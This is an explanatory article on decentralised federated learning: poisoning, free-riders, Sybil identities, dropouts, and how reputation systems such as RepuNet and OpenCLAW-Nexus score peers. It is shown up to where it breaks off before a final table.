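# Free-riding, fake identities and intermittent participation in decentralised federated learning, and how trust systems cope

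## How does federated learning work without a server, and what can go wrong besides poisoning?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its holders. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or the changes to them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold typed text and photographs that would make good training data but that owners may not want to upload. In their version, a central server runs the process. Decentralised federated learning (DFL) has no server, so the participants, or peers, exchange and combine models among themselves.

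Without a server, no single machine's failure stops the training, and peers don't all have to trust one operator. But no central party admits members, checks their work or decides which version of the model is current. The best-known danger is poisoning, in which a peer sends updates meant to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it. Three other problems can arise even when nobody wants to harm the model: some peers take the result and contribute nothing, one party poses as many peers, and peers drop out, sometimes for good.

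### One round with a server, one round without

Suppose ten clinics, A to J, want a model that reads chest X-rays, and none of them may hand over its patients' images. With a server, a round of McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, Federated Averaging, begins when the server picks some of the clinics at random and sends them the current model. Each chosen clinic trains the model on its own images for a few passes and sends back the result, its update. The server then performs the aggregation, which is a weighted average:

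w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the model from clinic k, nₖ is the number of training examples at that clinic, and n is the total. A clinic with 2,000 images counts twice as much as one with 1,000. The server has to trust the nₖ each clinic reports, because the images never leave the clinic.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often does not produce a useful model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the average performed badly. When both models had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training data than either model alone. It therefore matters that all participants begin a round from the same model, which the server ensures by sending it to them.

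Now remove the server and arrange the clinics in a ring, so that A has links to B and J, B to A and C, and so on round. Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe the typical DFL round: every peer trains on its own data, exchanges updates with its neighbours, and averages what it receives with its own model. Then it starts again. The average now runs over neighbours only:

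xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ

The weight Wᵢⱼ sets how much peer j influences peer i. It is zero where two peers have no link, and each peer's weights add up to one. With equal weights on the ring, clinic A averages its own model with B's and J's, giving each a weight of one third. This form comes from *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), in which each peer takes one small training step per round, before or after the averaging.

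There are now ten models instead of one, and changes spread slowly between them. Clinic F is five links from A. Ignoring further training, A's original model makes up 2/243 of F's after five rounds, or less than one per cent. A server averaging over equal datasets would have given it a tenth in one round. Over many rounds the shares even out and the ten models converge. Lian and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the method converges at the same rate as its centralised counterpart. On slow networks it ran up to ten times faster, because no machine has to communicate with all the others. Their proof assumes that the weights stay fixed and that every peer computes honestly and takes part in every round.

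### The jobs the server did

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for Android phones, where averaging is a small part of what the server does.

The server controls admission. Phones report in when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and the server selects a few hundred for each round from what may be tens of thousands. Google wanted the phones' owners to stay anonymous, so the system checks the device instead of the person. It uses remote attestation, which verifies cryptographically that the phone and its software are genuine. *Project Florida* (2023), another server-based platform, has an authentication service that does a similar check before a device may join. Attestation doesn't stop one person from joining under many identities, because someone who owns a hundred genuine phones can pass the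 check with each of them. Bonawitz and colleagues mention such "content farms" but leave them out of scope.

The server also holds the current model, so a phone that has been away for a month starts from the same version as every other phone. It uses an open connection to check whether a phone is still there. It ignores stragglers and abandons the round if too few phones report. It also logs each step, so engineers can distinguish a phone that trained but failed to upload from one that failed just after loading the model.

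In principle a server can also compare all the updates to find odd ones, but protecting privacy makes this harder. Google deliberately gave up part of that ability. Its system can use secure aggregation, an encryption protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, and it stores no lasting record of any single phone's update.

On the ring, either the clinics do these jobs themselves or nobody does. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) points out that each device has to decide for itself which peers to learn from. Clinic A, for example, keeps its own notes on B and J but has none on F. A clinic that returns after an absence can ask a neighbour for a recent model, but its two neighbours hold different ones. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) list three jobs that someone must take over: finding reliable partners,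 combining their updates, and agreeing on which model is valid. They use a reputation score, a number that summarises a peer's past behaviour, for all three.

Even without a server, some authority usually remains. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that somebody still has to choose the model and training settings, and to find the fault when training breaks.

### Degrees of decentralisation

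Decentralised systems are arranged in different ways. The ring of clinics is a pure peer-to-peer graph, with no shared record and no common model. Of the 35 designs that Gabrielli and colleagues reviewed, 23 use ordinary peer-to-peer methods. The other 12 use a blockchain, which is a ledger that is copied across many computers and can only be added to. Most of these 12 date from 2019 to 2022.

*Decentralized Federated Learning* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical ledger-based round. The first block holds the starting model. A clinic trains from the latest shared model and adds a block with its update and its identifier. Once enough different clients have contributed, a smart contract (a program that runs on the ledger) combines the updates. Clients are told apart by their identifiers, so one party with enough identifiers can fill the quota alone. Other designs split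 the work further. In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025), contributors upload their updates to a storage network, a committee of validators aggregates them, and auditors check the cryptographic receipts. The ledger holds only references to the files.

A system that uses a ledger still needs a way to decide who may join. Anyone can join a public chain, while a private or consortium chain has one or more gatekeepers. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes a system that trains without a central server but relies on a central certificate authority to admit devices. The authority signs each device's key, and the device then proves on the ledger that it holds a valid certificate, without revealing the key.

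A design can also keep an aggregator but let the peers decide who joins. The aggregator may be a fixed server or, as in a scheme that Hallaji and colleagues describe, a peer that takes the role for one round. OpenCLAW-Nexus is close to this type. Each computer creates its own identity by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, the peer that starts a round picks participants from its known peers, and a few peers do the aggregation. As in the ledger designs, the network votes on whether to accept the new model.

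| The server's job | Peer-to-peer graph | Shared ledger | Aggregator with decentralised admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting members | Each peer chooses whom to listen to | Open to all, or one or more gatekeepers | Peers, by scores or common rules |
| Comparing all updates | Nobody | Validators or a smart contract | The aggregator |
| Holding the current model | Nobody; each peer has its own version | The ledger, or storage it points to | The aggregator, which sends it out |
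| Keeping records | Each peer, about its own neighbours | The ledger | The aggregator, the peers or both |

These differences determine which defences can work. A detector that needs to compare ten updates can run at an aggregator or on a ledger where the updates are readable, but not at clinic A, which receives only two.

### Poisoning and the narrow view of a single peer

A receives a long list of numbers from B. A cannot look at B's X-rays or tell from the numbers how B produced them. B may have trained on deliberately mislabelled images (data poisoning) or altered the parameters directly (model poisoning). *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many variants of both.

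Plain averaging gives no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single dishonest participant who knows the other updates can make any weighted average come out as whatever it likes. It works out what the others will add, subtracts that from its target and scales up the difference to offset its own small weight. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the pull of a minority of outliers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean, and Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum:

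- The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum selects one whole model, the one with the smallest total squared distance to its closest n − f − 2 fellows, where n is the number of models and f the number that may be bad.

Krum's guarantee holds for f bad models out of n only if 2f + 2 < n. An aggregator with all ten clinics' models can therefore tolerate three bad ones, but clinic A has only three models, including its own, so it can't tolerate any. With f = 1, Krum would compare each model with 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 others. The median works better for A because, if only B is bad, each parameter's median still lies within the range of A's and J's values. If B and J are both bad, the median fails too.

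For these guarantees, both Yin and colleagues and Blanchard and colleagues also assume that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, so that honest updates differ only by chance. Real participants often have data that is non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), which means that it differs systematically from peer to peer. If D is a children's clinic, its honest update will be far from the others, and a rule that removes outliers may remove the network's only information about children. In their survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) conclude that non-IID data weakens robust aggregation and makes attackers harder to detect.

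### Free-riders, Sybils and absent peers

A free-rider is a peer that gets the model, or a reward, without contributing the training work or data the others expect of it. For example, Clinic G might return the model it received with slight changes, train on fifty images but declare five thousand, or send nothing. Gabrielli and colleagues note that participants commonly receive the same model whatever they contribute, so they have little reason to contribute much. By their count, five of the 12 blockchain designs address incentives, but none of the 23 peer-to-peer designs does.

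A Sybil is a fake identity, one of several that a single party runs. Where an identity is just a key pair, as in OpenCLAW-Nexus, making a new one takes almost no effort. Without some authority to vouch for identities, peers cannot in general establish that two identities belong to different parties. If G, H, I and J are all one party, it has four of the ten votes and can send four bad models, one more than Krum can tolerate. But there may be no misbehaviour to observe, because all four may send good updates to collect four rewards or build up four good records.

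Intermittent participation means that peers go offline and return, or leave for good, whether by choice or through failure. One absence turns the ring into a line. If C and H are both away, the network splits into two groups of four that learn nothing from each other. Absences may not be random. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, whose phones charge at different hours, so the mix of data changes with the time of day.

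The term "free-riding" implies a motive, but a peer's neighbours can observe only its messages. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) classifies participants by the reasons for their behaviour in an earlier kind of peer-to-peer system, where people store backups on one another's computers. Altruistic participants follow the protocol regardless of self-interest, rational ones deviate when it benefits them, and "Byzantine" ones may do anything, because they are broken or hostile.

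If clinic E sends F nothing this week, E may have lost power, it may be saving computing time while still collecting its neighbours' models, or it may want to cut F off. F can't tell which from the silence alone. D, on E's other side, may have received E's update on time and think well of E. If F complains, Aiyer and colleagues observe, the dispute becomes "he said/she said", and no third party can easily tell a justified accusation from a false one.

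Trust systems cope partly by ignoring why a node went silent. A node refuses service to any other node that fails to send what it should. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions a costlier arrangement for ledgers, in which each client deposits cryptocurrency and pays a penalty if it drops out. Both rules treat a clinic with a broken router the same as one that went offline to save electricity.

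## How do peers score one another when nobody is in charge?

Clinic A can compare the model B sends today with B's earlier models and with its own, though it can't see B's images or motives. A trust system builds on such comparisons in four steps: a peer observes its neighbours, condenses the observations into a reputation score, shares scores with other peers, and acts on the result, for instance by ignoring a neighbour's update. *Distributed Ledger-based Gossiping for Decentralized Federated Learning* (Hunkeler, 2024) divides reputation systems into gathering, scoring and response, and counts peers' opinions as part of gathering. Sharing is a separate step here because it carries a separate risk. A can't check J's reports about B the way it can check its own observations of B.

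Scoring also needs a standard of comparison, and anyone who can influence that standard can influence the scores. A server could test every update on a small set of trusted labelled examples. Peers without a server have to base the standard on their own models, their neighbours' past behaviour, what the majority does, or a dataset that everyone accepts.

### RepuNet: each peer keeps its own scores

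Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, present a design that would suit the ring of clinics, since it needs neither a ledger nor a common model. Each peer runs its own scoring module, which rates every neighbour once a round on four metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best:

- Model similarity compares the received model with the peer's own. It averages four standard measures, among them cosine similarity (whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction) and ordinary distance.
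- The fraction of parameters changed shows how much of the neighbour's model has moved, compared with earlier rounds.
- Arrival latency compares the model's delay with the past average. Delays up to 150 per cent of that average cost nothing.
- Message volume compares the neighbour's traffic with what peers across the network sent in the previous round, to catch a peer that floods it.

Some of the penalties that Marroqui Penalva and colleagues call soft begin with a sudden drop in the score. Suppose the fraction changed has averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The limit is then (0.40 + 0.05) × 1.05, or about 0.47. Just below the limit, the score on this part of the metric is 1. At 0.48 it is 0.45, because the penalty formula starts from one half. The latency formula has the same drop. An honest clinic whose model changes a little more than usual after it gets a new scanner could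 lose about half its score on this part at once.

The module then adds up the four metrics, giving the most weight to the one that has moved furthest from its past average:

wⱼ = |mⱼ − μⱼ| / Σₖ |mₖ − μₖ|

Here mⱼ is this round's value of metric j and μⱼ is its historical average. A lower limit on the weights keeps every metric in the sum. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a metric that suddenly improves also gains weight.

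One of the experiments followed a neighbour that began sending poisoned models in round 7:

| Metric | Value, round 6 | Value, round 7 | Weight, round 6 | Weight, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model similarity | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Fraction changed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Arrival latency | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Message volume | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The weighted scores are 0.85 for round 6 and 0.48 for round 7. With four equal weights, round 7 would have scored 0.62, just above the usual rejection threshold of 0.6. The shifting weights therefore stop a poisoner from making up for bad models by delivering them on time.

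The module averages this score with the scores from past rounds to get the peer's reputation, so that one bad round doesn't ruin a good record. Averaging also slows the module's reaction. If the old reputation and the new score counted equally, the poisoner's reputation would be 0.67 after round 7 and fall below 0.6 only after round 8.

As a last step, the module can mix its own rating of a peer with the plain average of the ratings it receives from neighbours, in proportions that the operator sets. Suppose A's own rating of B is 0.48 and counts for 70 per cent, while A's other neighbours report an average of 0.90. B's final score is then 0.61, which passes. Only peers with an active scoring module may send ratings. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues take this as a guarantee that the raters are trustworthy, but it is a weak one because a peer can run the module and still send false ratings.

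If the final reputation is below 0.6, the peer discards the neighbour's model for that round. Otherwise it includes the model in its average, with a weight proportional to the reputation. It never disconnects a neighbour, so a rejected peer can recover.

### How well RepuNet did in tests

Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested RepuNet with 10 to 25 emulated peers on a single machine. The peers learned to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with non-IID data. In most tests, between 30 and 60 per cent of the peers began to misbehave in round 7. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, shows the effect of poisoning:

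| Setting | F1 with RepuNet, round 8 | F1 without, round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all peers linked, 30% attackers | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| MNIST, ring, 30% attackers | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, all peers linked, 60% attackers | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 30% attackers from round 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% attackers from round 1 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The two columns come from different rounds. In the tests where poisoning began in round 7, the protected models had been under attack for two rounds and the unprotected ones for five, so longer exposure may explain some of the difference. The mismatch matters less in the tests where the attack ran from the start, and the gaps are large there too. RepuNet probably helps against this kind of poisoning, but the table isn't enough to tell by how much. In a CIFAR-10 test where the peers' data differed most, the gain was small (0.51 against 0.43), and it disappeared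 when attackers poisoned only every second or third round.

The paper's abstract reports much higher F1 scores, above 95 per cent on MNIST and about 76 per cent on CIFAR-10, than the full table, where the highest values are 0.69 and 0.54. The runs lasted 20 rounds, so the abstract may refer to a later point in training, but no result in the paper matches its figures. The table is the better guide because it lists the setting and round.

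RepuNet also lowered the scores of peers that delayed their models by 20 to 100 seconds or flooded the network. The scores of peers that began flooding in round 7 fell from about 0.98 to between 0.38 and 0.48, while those of honest peers stayed around 0.80. Without any attack, the scoring lengthened training from 5 to 5.7 minutes. The tests ran on one machine, where few honest peers are late by accident, so they were easier than a real network would be.

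RepuNet compares a neighbour with the peer's own model, the neighbour's earlier behaviour and the traffic of the whole network. Peers had several clean rounds from which to learn what was normal when an attack began in round 7, but only round 0 when it began in round 1. A neighbour that behaves badly from the start can make that behaviour the baseline for two of the four metrics, parameter change and latency. The comparison with A's own model can still lower its score, as can message volume if it floods the network. But the model comparison also penalises D, the children's clinic, whose honest model differs from A's every week. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues leave Sybils and passive participants out of scope because, they argue, catching them requires identity checks or secure exchanges.

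### OpenCLAW-Nexus: counting good and bad rounds

OpenCLAW-Nexus, the system in which a few peers do the aggregation and the network votes on the result, uses an older and simpler kind of score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed it for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers are strangers. The score estimates the chance that the next transaction will go well:

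(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

"The Beta Reputation System", by Jøsang and Ismail, adds one to a peer's counts of good and bad transactions, then divides the good count by the total. A seller with seven good transactions and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. Adding one to each count gives a stranger 0.5 and prevents a single transaction from producing a perfect score or a zero. The system is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the two counts. The counts also show how much evidence lies behind a score, since 80 out of 100 is more certain than 8 out of 10. Because people change, the system includes a forgetting factor that shrinks old counts.

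Jia and colleagues call the two counts α and β and start both at 1. After each round, they multiply both by 0.95 and add 1 to α if the peer did well or to β if it did badly. The reputation is r = α / (α + β). A new peer with two good rounds, a bad one and another good one would fare as follows:

| Round | Outcome | α | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Good | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
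| 2 | Good | 2.85 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Bad | 2.71 | 1.86 | 0.59 |
| 4 | Good | 3.57 | 1.76 | 0.67 |

The bad round lowered this peer's score by 0.17, but it would lower a long-standing peer's score much less. Ageing keeps the sum of α and β from ever exceeding 20, however long the record. A peer with a long and spotless history has α close to 20 and β close to 0, so one bad round takes its score from 1 to 0.95. If it then misbehaved in every round, its score would stay above 0.6 for nine rounds. This memory protects honest peers from bad luck, but it also gives a peer with a good reputation time to abuse it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and analyse only attackers that behave badly throughout.

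At least three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a peer's round was good. Each adds the peer's update to the model and checks whether accuracy rises on its own portion of a public benchmark, a set of labelled examples available to everyone. A public schedule assigns the portions, so evaluators can't pick examples that suit them. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues set aside 5,000 training images as the benchmark. If three evaluators each erred 15 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong in about 6 per cent of cases. Evaluators that share software and a benchmark will share some errors, so Jia and colleagues allow for the majority being wrong in about 17 per cent of cases.

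The score then makes up 30 per cent of the formula that selects peers for training; the rest depends on hardware, workload and network delay. It also multiplies the peer's weight in the average and determines the weight of its vote on the new model. To pass, the model needs votes worth 67 per cent of the voters' total reputation.

### How far apart do good and bad peers get?

Jia and colleagues derive the expected gap between an honest and a bad peer. If h is the honest peer's chance of a good verdict and b the bad peer's, the gap after T rounds is

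(h − b) · S / (2λᵀ + S), where S = 1 + λ + … + λᵀ⁻¹

and λ is the ageing factor, 0.95. The fraction starts at zero and approaches 1, so the gap approaches h − b. After 10 rounds it has reached 87 per cent of that value, and after 50 rounds 99 per cent. The derivation assumes that h and b never change.

In practice the scores separated more slowly. Jia and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 machines in nine cloud regions. Of these, 200 trained the model, and half of those took part in any one round. One in five peers was unreliable and failed 40 per cent of the time. It took about 50 rounds for honest peers to score above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. Peers sat out half the rounds, but that explains only part of the delay.

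The final scores don't fit the formula either. A peer that fails 40 per cent of the time gets good verdicts in 60 per cent of rounds, so its score should settle near 0.60, or near 0.57 if evaluators err as often as Jia and colleagues allow. The reported score is below 0.40, which would require bad verdicts in more than 60 per cent of rounds. The score chart labels these peers "Byzantine", so they may have misbehaved more often than the text implies.

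Choosing peers partly by reputation still made training more dependable. Jia and colleagues count a round as successful if it finishes in time with enough updates, passes the vote and doesn't lower accuracy on the benchmark. With reputation in the selection formula, 91.9 per cent of rounds succeeded, against 71.8 per cent with random selection. Selection by hardware capability alone reached about 83 per cent, so reputation added roughly nine of those 20 percentage points.

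The effect on the model was smaller. With 20 per cent of peers sending reversed updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.6 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the best decentralised alternative and 73.1 for a method in which a server holds trusted data. Most of the results come from single runs, and Jia and colleagues draw no conclusion from the 1.2-point difference. A 20-point difference is less likely to be due to chance, but without repeated runs nobody knows how much it would vary.

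Weighting peers by their scores probably gives only modest protection. If a fifth of the peers are bad and score 0.40 while the rest score 0.85, the bad peers' share of the average falls from 20 per cent to about 10. The result is still a weighted average, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that one dishonest participant can steer any such average, so the vote has to catch what the weighting lets through. For the first 50 of the 100 training rounds, before the scores of good and bad peers had separated, the weighting did about as well as plain averaging.

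### Sharing scores through a ledger

On the ring, A has no dealings with F and can learn about it only from others, whose reports may be false. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. Jøsang and Ismail suggest discounting each opinion according to the reputation of the person who gives it. That helps against raters with poor reputations, but a peer can train honestly, earn a high score and then lie about its neighbours.

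A peer may also tell A one thing about F and tell C another. A shared ledger prevents this, because everyone reads the same entry. Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, built such a system from the design in Hunkeler's thesis. Each peer compares the models it receives with its own by cosine similarity and cubes the result, which widens the gap between good and poor matches. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.73 and 0.5 becomes 0.13. The peer writes each result to the ledger as its opinion of the sender. A smart contract averages the opinions about each peer, counting only pairs that have exchanged models and rated each other. If the averages vary widely, the contract lowers those far from the median. A peer two standard deviations away has its score divided by 16. Peers then use the scores as weights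 when they combine models.

With ten fully connected peers learning MNIST, accuracy stayed high even when half of them added random noise to their models. It was higher than with Krum or plain averaging. However, the peers' ratings on the ledger split them into two camps. In a run with four poisoners, honest peers rated each other highly and the poisoners poorly, while the poisoners did the reverse. The poisoners rated each other even more highly than the honest peers rated each other. One honest peer and one poisoner received middling ratings from both sides. Von der Assen and colleagues report that each camp mostly combined models with its own members, so the system didn't have to determine which camp was honest. A newcomer would have to, but couldn't do so from the ledger's ratings alone.

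In another test, two of the ten peers submitted random opinions from round five. The contract cut both peers' reputations to zero, but Hunkeler notes that their false opinions stayed in the system and kept disturbing everyone's scores. Random opinions are also easier to detect than coordinated false ones.

The ledger adds delay and cost. Plain averaging took 0.03 seconds and Krum took 0.33. The ledger system took 0.47 seconds when the ledger confirmed entries immediately, and about 9 seconds when it added a block every 12 seconds, as the public Ethereum ledger does. Every peer rates every other, so three peers produce six opinions a round and ten produce 90. On Ethereum, at April 2024 prices, the fees for one training run would have been $13 for three peers and $79 for ten. Von der Assen and colleagues avoided the fees with a private ledger, which depends on approved validators and on a trusted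 party to set it up.

A shared ledger gives peers a reliable record of who reported what and when, and lets them check that nobody has altered a score since. The record is no evidence that the report was true. In *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023), auditors judge the updates and post the scores to the ledger. New scores take time to appear there, so a peer can ask an auditor for the latest one and compare it with the ledger later. An auditor that misquoted the score loses its deposit, but one that misjudged the update and posted the wrong score passes the check. The effects of such an error can last a long time. A peer judged malicious loses half its reputation, while a peer whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average gains 0.01 a round. A peer cut from 0.8 to 0.4 by mistake would need 40 such rounds to recover.

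*Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (Shrestha, 2025) proposes an unimplemented design that separates computing trust scores from acting on them. A coordinator computes the scores off the ledger, using its own validation data or a substitute. The ledger records which updates the coordinator accepted, and a smart contract uses that record to pay rewards and confiscate deposits, but it cannot check the coordinator's judgement.

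### Agreement with the majority, or a common test?

Peers that have no trusted examples can still compare updates with one another. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) define trust by this comparison in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*. Their system blends each update with its nearest neighbours, then applies a variant of Krum that keeps the updates closest together. A peer gains reputation when the filter accepts its update and loses reputation when the filter rejects it, with a further adjustment for the update's distance from the rest. The system needs no test data, but it assumes that the server or ledger network doing the filtering is secure.

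Over time, such a score approaches the share of rounds in which the filter accepts the peer. Bouchiha and Blanc found that with other filters too, the scores closely followed each filter's rates of correct and false alarms. Such a reputation adds memory to a filter but can't correct its systematic mistakes. If an attacker's updates pass nine times out of ten, its score will be high. If the filter rejects D's honest updates in most rounds because children's X-rays look different, D's score will be low, and more rounds will only add evidence for that low score.

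A public benchmark avoids this dependence on the majority, provided that everyone can agree on one. Jia and colleagues list that agreement as an assumption and note the risk that peers will tune their updates to the benchmark. Their method also needs tasks with answers that evaluators can mark right or wrong, which rules out most text generation. Someone would have to supply the ten clinics with labelled X-rays that are free of privacy restrictions and represent all their patients. If the set contained no X-rays of children, three honest evaluators could test D's update, find no improvement and vote it down.

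## What do free-riders do, and what does it cost the others?

Tests of trust scores mostly use poisoners, which want the model to fail. A free-rider wants the model to succeed so that it can use or sell it, which gives it good reason to send harmless updates. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first study of how a free-rider might do this and, like most later work, it assumes a server.

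Lin and colleagues write that some clients free-ride because they have no suitable data or worry too much about privacy to use the data they have, while others want to save computing time. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues call peers that lack data or computing power anonymous free-riders, and peers that have both but hold them back selfish free-riders. If a clinic without X-rays free-rides, it can slow the others down, but it doesn't deprive them of any data. If a clinic with 5,000 X-rays free-rides, the others also lose whatever the model would have learned from those images.

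A selfish free-rider may start out honest. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) considers organisations that train together for a long time. One of them may stop contributing after a budget cut, or because a partner has become a competitor, while still receiving the model. A contract may oblige it to train, but gives the others no technical way to check that it does.

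### What free-riders send

The simplest free-rider sends nothing. This works wherever peers receive the model before they have done any work, a risk that *DeRelayL* (2026) points out for systems without a server. But sending nothing is easy to notice, so a free-rider that wants a reward or a good score has to send something.

A free-rider can return the model it received unchanged. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) calls this plain free-riding. A server can spot it by checking whether the returned model is identical to the one it sent. The free-rider can hide the copying by adding random noise. In the paper's tests, the free-rider measured how much the shared model had changed in the first round, added noise of about that size, and reduced the noise as training went on.

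Lin and colleagues proposed a better disguise, the delta weights attack, in which the free-rider sends the difference between the last two shared models as its own update. Apart from a scaling factor, this difference is the average of what everyone sent in the previous round, so it looks much like an honest update.

Free-riders who can see other peers' updates can copy one, with or without added noise. Free-riders can also do a token amount of real training. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a client that duplicates a very small dataset until it is as large as the average one. A system that scores clients only by the amount of data can't distinguish this client from an honest one.

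### How much progress the others lose

Suppose the ten clinics have a server and equal weights, and start a round from the same model. One of its parameters is 2.0, and honest training would raise it to 3.0. If three clinics return the model unchanged, the new value is

(7 × 3.0 + 3 × 2.0) / 10 = 2.7

The average has moved only 70 per cent as far as it would have with ten honest clinics. Other kinds of free-riding have different effects:

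| What three of the ten clinics send | New value of the parameter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0, averaged over the other seven |
| The model they received | 2.7 |
| That model plus noise | 2.7, plus or minus about a sixth of the noise each one adds |
| The previous round's change | 3.0, if the previous round also added 1.0 |
| A copy of one honest update | About 3.0, but the copied clinic counts four times |
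| An update from token training | About 3.0 if their few images are typical |

A free-rider that sends nothing slows the others less than one that returns the model unchanged, because the server leaves silent clinics out of the average. The slowdown also depends on how the server weights the clinics. If it weights them by the number of images they report, and one free-rider declares 5,000 while nine honest clinics have 1,000 each, the free-rider gets 36 per cent of the weight and slows the round more than three free-riders with equal weights would. Nakamura uses a plain average to avoid this.

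The honest clinics can make up the lost ground, because they start the next round from 2.7 and push on. Suppose honest training covers half the remaining distance to the best model in every round. If free-riders with a share s of the weight return the model, the fraction of the distance left after each round is

(1 − s) × 0.5 + s

| Free-riders' share of the weight | Rounds needed to cover 99% of the distance |
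|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 30% | 11 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 90 |

In the same example, free-riders that hold 30 per cent of the weight and repeat the previous round's change barely slow the training, which takes eight rounds. Their updates add no new information, but they move the model further in the direction it was already going.

Fraboni and colleagues proved that free-riders, whether plain or disguised, can get the model they want. On average, the model that honest clients train alongside free-riders approaches the one they would have trained alone, and the difference shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that at least one client is honest, that training would converge without the free-riders, that each client's error is bowl-shaped (a quadratic function) near its best model, and that the random noise in training stays constant. The outcome still varies from run to run, and it varies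 more when the free-riders declare more data or add more noise. In a further version of the proof, where both the training noise and the free-riders' noise fade away during training, this variation disappears too.

At the time, defences mostly looked for outlying updates. Fraboni and colleagues pointed out that such defences would miss a free-rider, whose update matches the shared model by design. They also tested the theory with five honest clients, on tasks such as recognising digits and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. Training slowed slightly when free-riders claimed to hold half the data. When they claimed 90 per cent, the model could not fully converge in a reasonable number of rounds. Its accuracy still ended up close to normal, because it had reached that level early in training.

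Besides slowing training, a free-rider gets the finished model and may be able to extract private information from it. Fraboni and colleagues were thinking of medical and pharmaceutical projects, where data is scarce and a model trained on it can be worth a great deal.

### When the missing data is unique

Fraboni and colleagues' baseline is a model trained by the honest clients alone, so their comparison leaves out what the free-riders could have contributed. If a selfish free-rider has data that nobody else has, the others can't make up for the missing data by training for more rounds.

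Suppose the ideal value of some parameter is 0 for nine of the clinics and 10 for D, the children's clinic, and the shared model settles at the average of the ideal values of the clinics that train. If all ten train, the parameter settles at 1. It rises only to about 1.1 if clinic A free-rides, but falls to 0 if D does, because D's data on children no longer affects it.

Experiments with crashed peers show the same distinction, since a crash also removes a peer's data. In *Stream Learning* (2026), the 30 per cent of peers with the most accurate models dropped out during training. When the data was spread evenly, the remaining peers held equivalent data and were essentially unaffected. *A Tale of Two Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes a network of 20 peers learning to recognise photographs, in which one peer failed twice. Training still converged, but to a slightly different model, because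 the training objective no longer included the lost data.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. If one X-ray in 20 shows a child, and accuracy on children falls from 90 to 50 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only two points.

### Lazy clients that copy

Copying is easy on a shared ledger because clients can read one another's models. Li, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)*, studied a system in which every client trains a model, broadcasts it, and then competes to add the next block to the ledger. Training and this competition, called mining, both take computing power. A "lazy client" copies another client's model and adds noise to hide the copying. *Federated Learning Meets Blockchain in Edge Computing* (2021) explains that a lazy client can then use the computing power it saved for mining, and so earn more rewards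 than clients that train.

Li and colleagues tested 20 clients with non-IID data. The table shows the best accuracy the system reached at each share of lazy clients:

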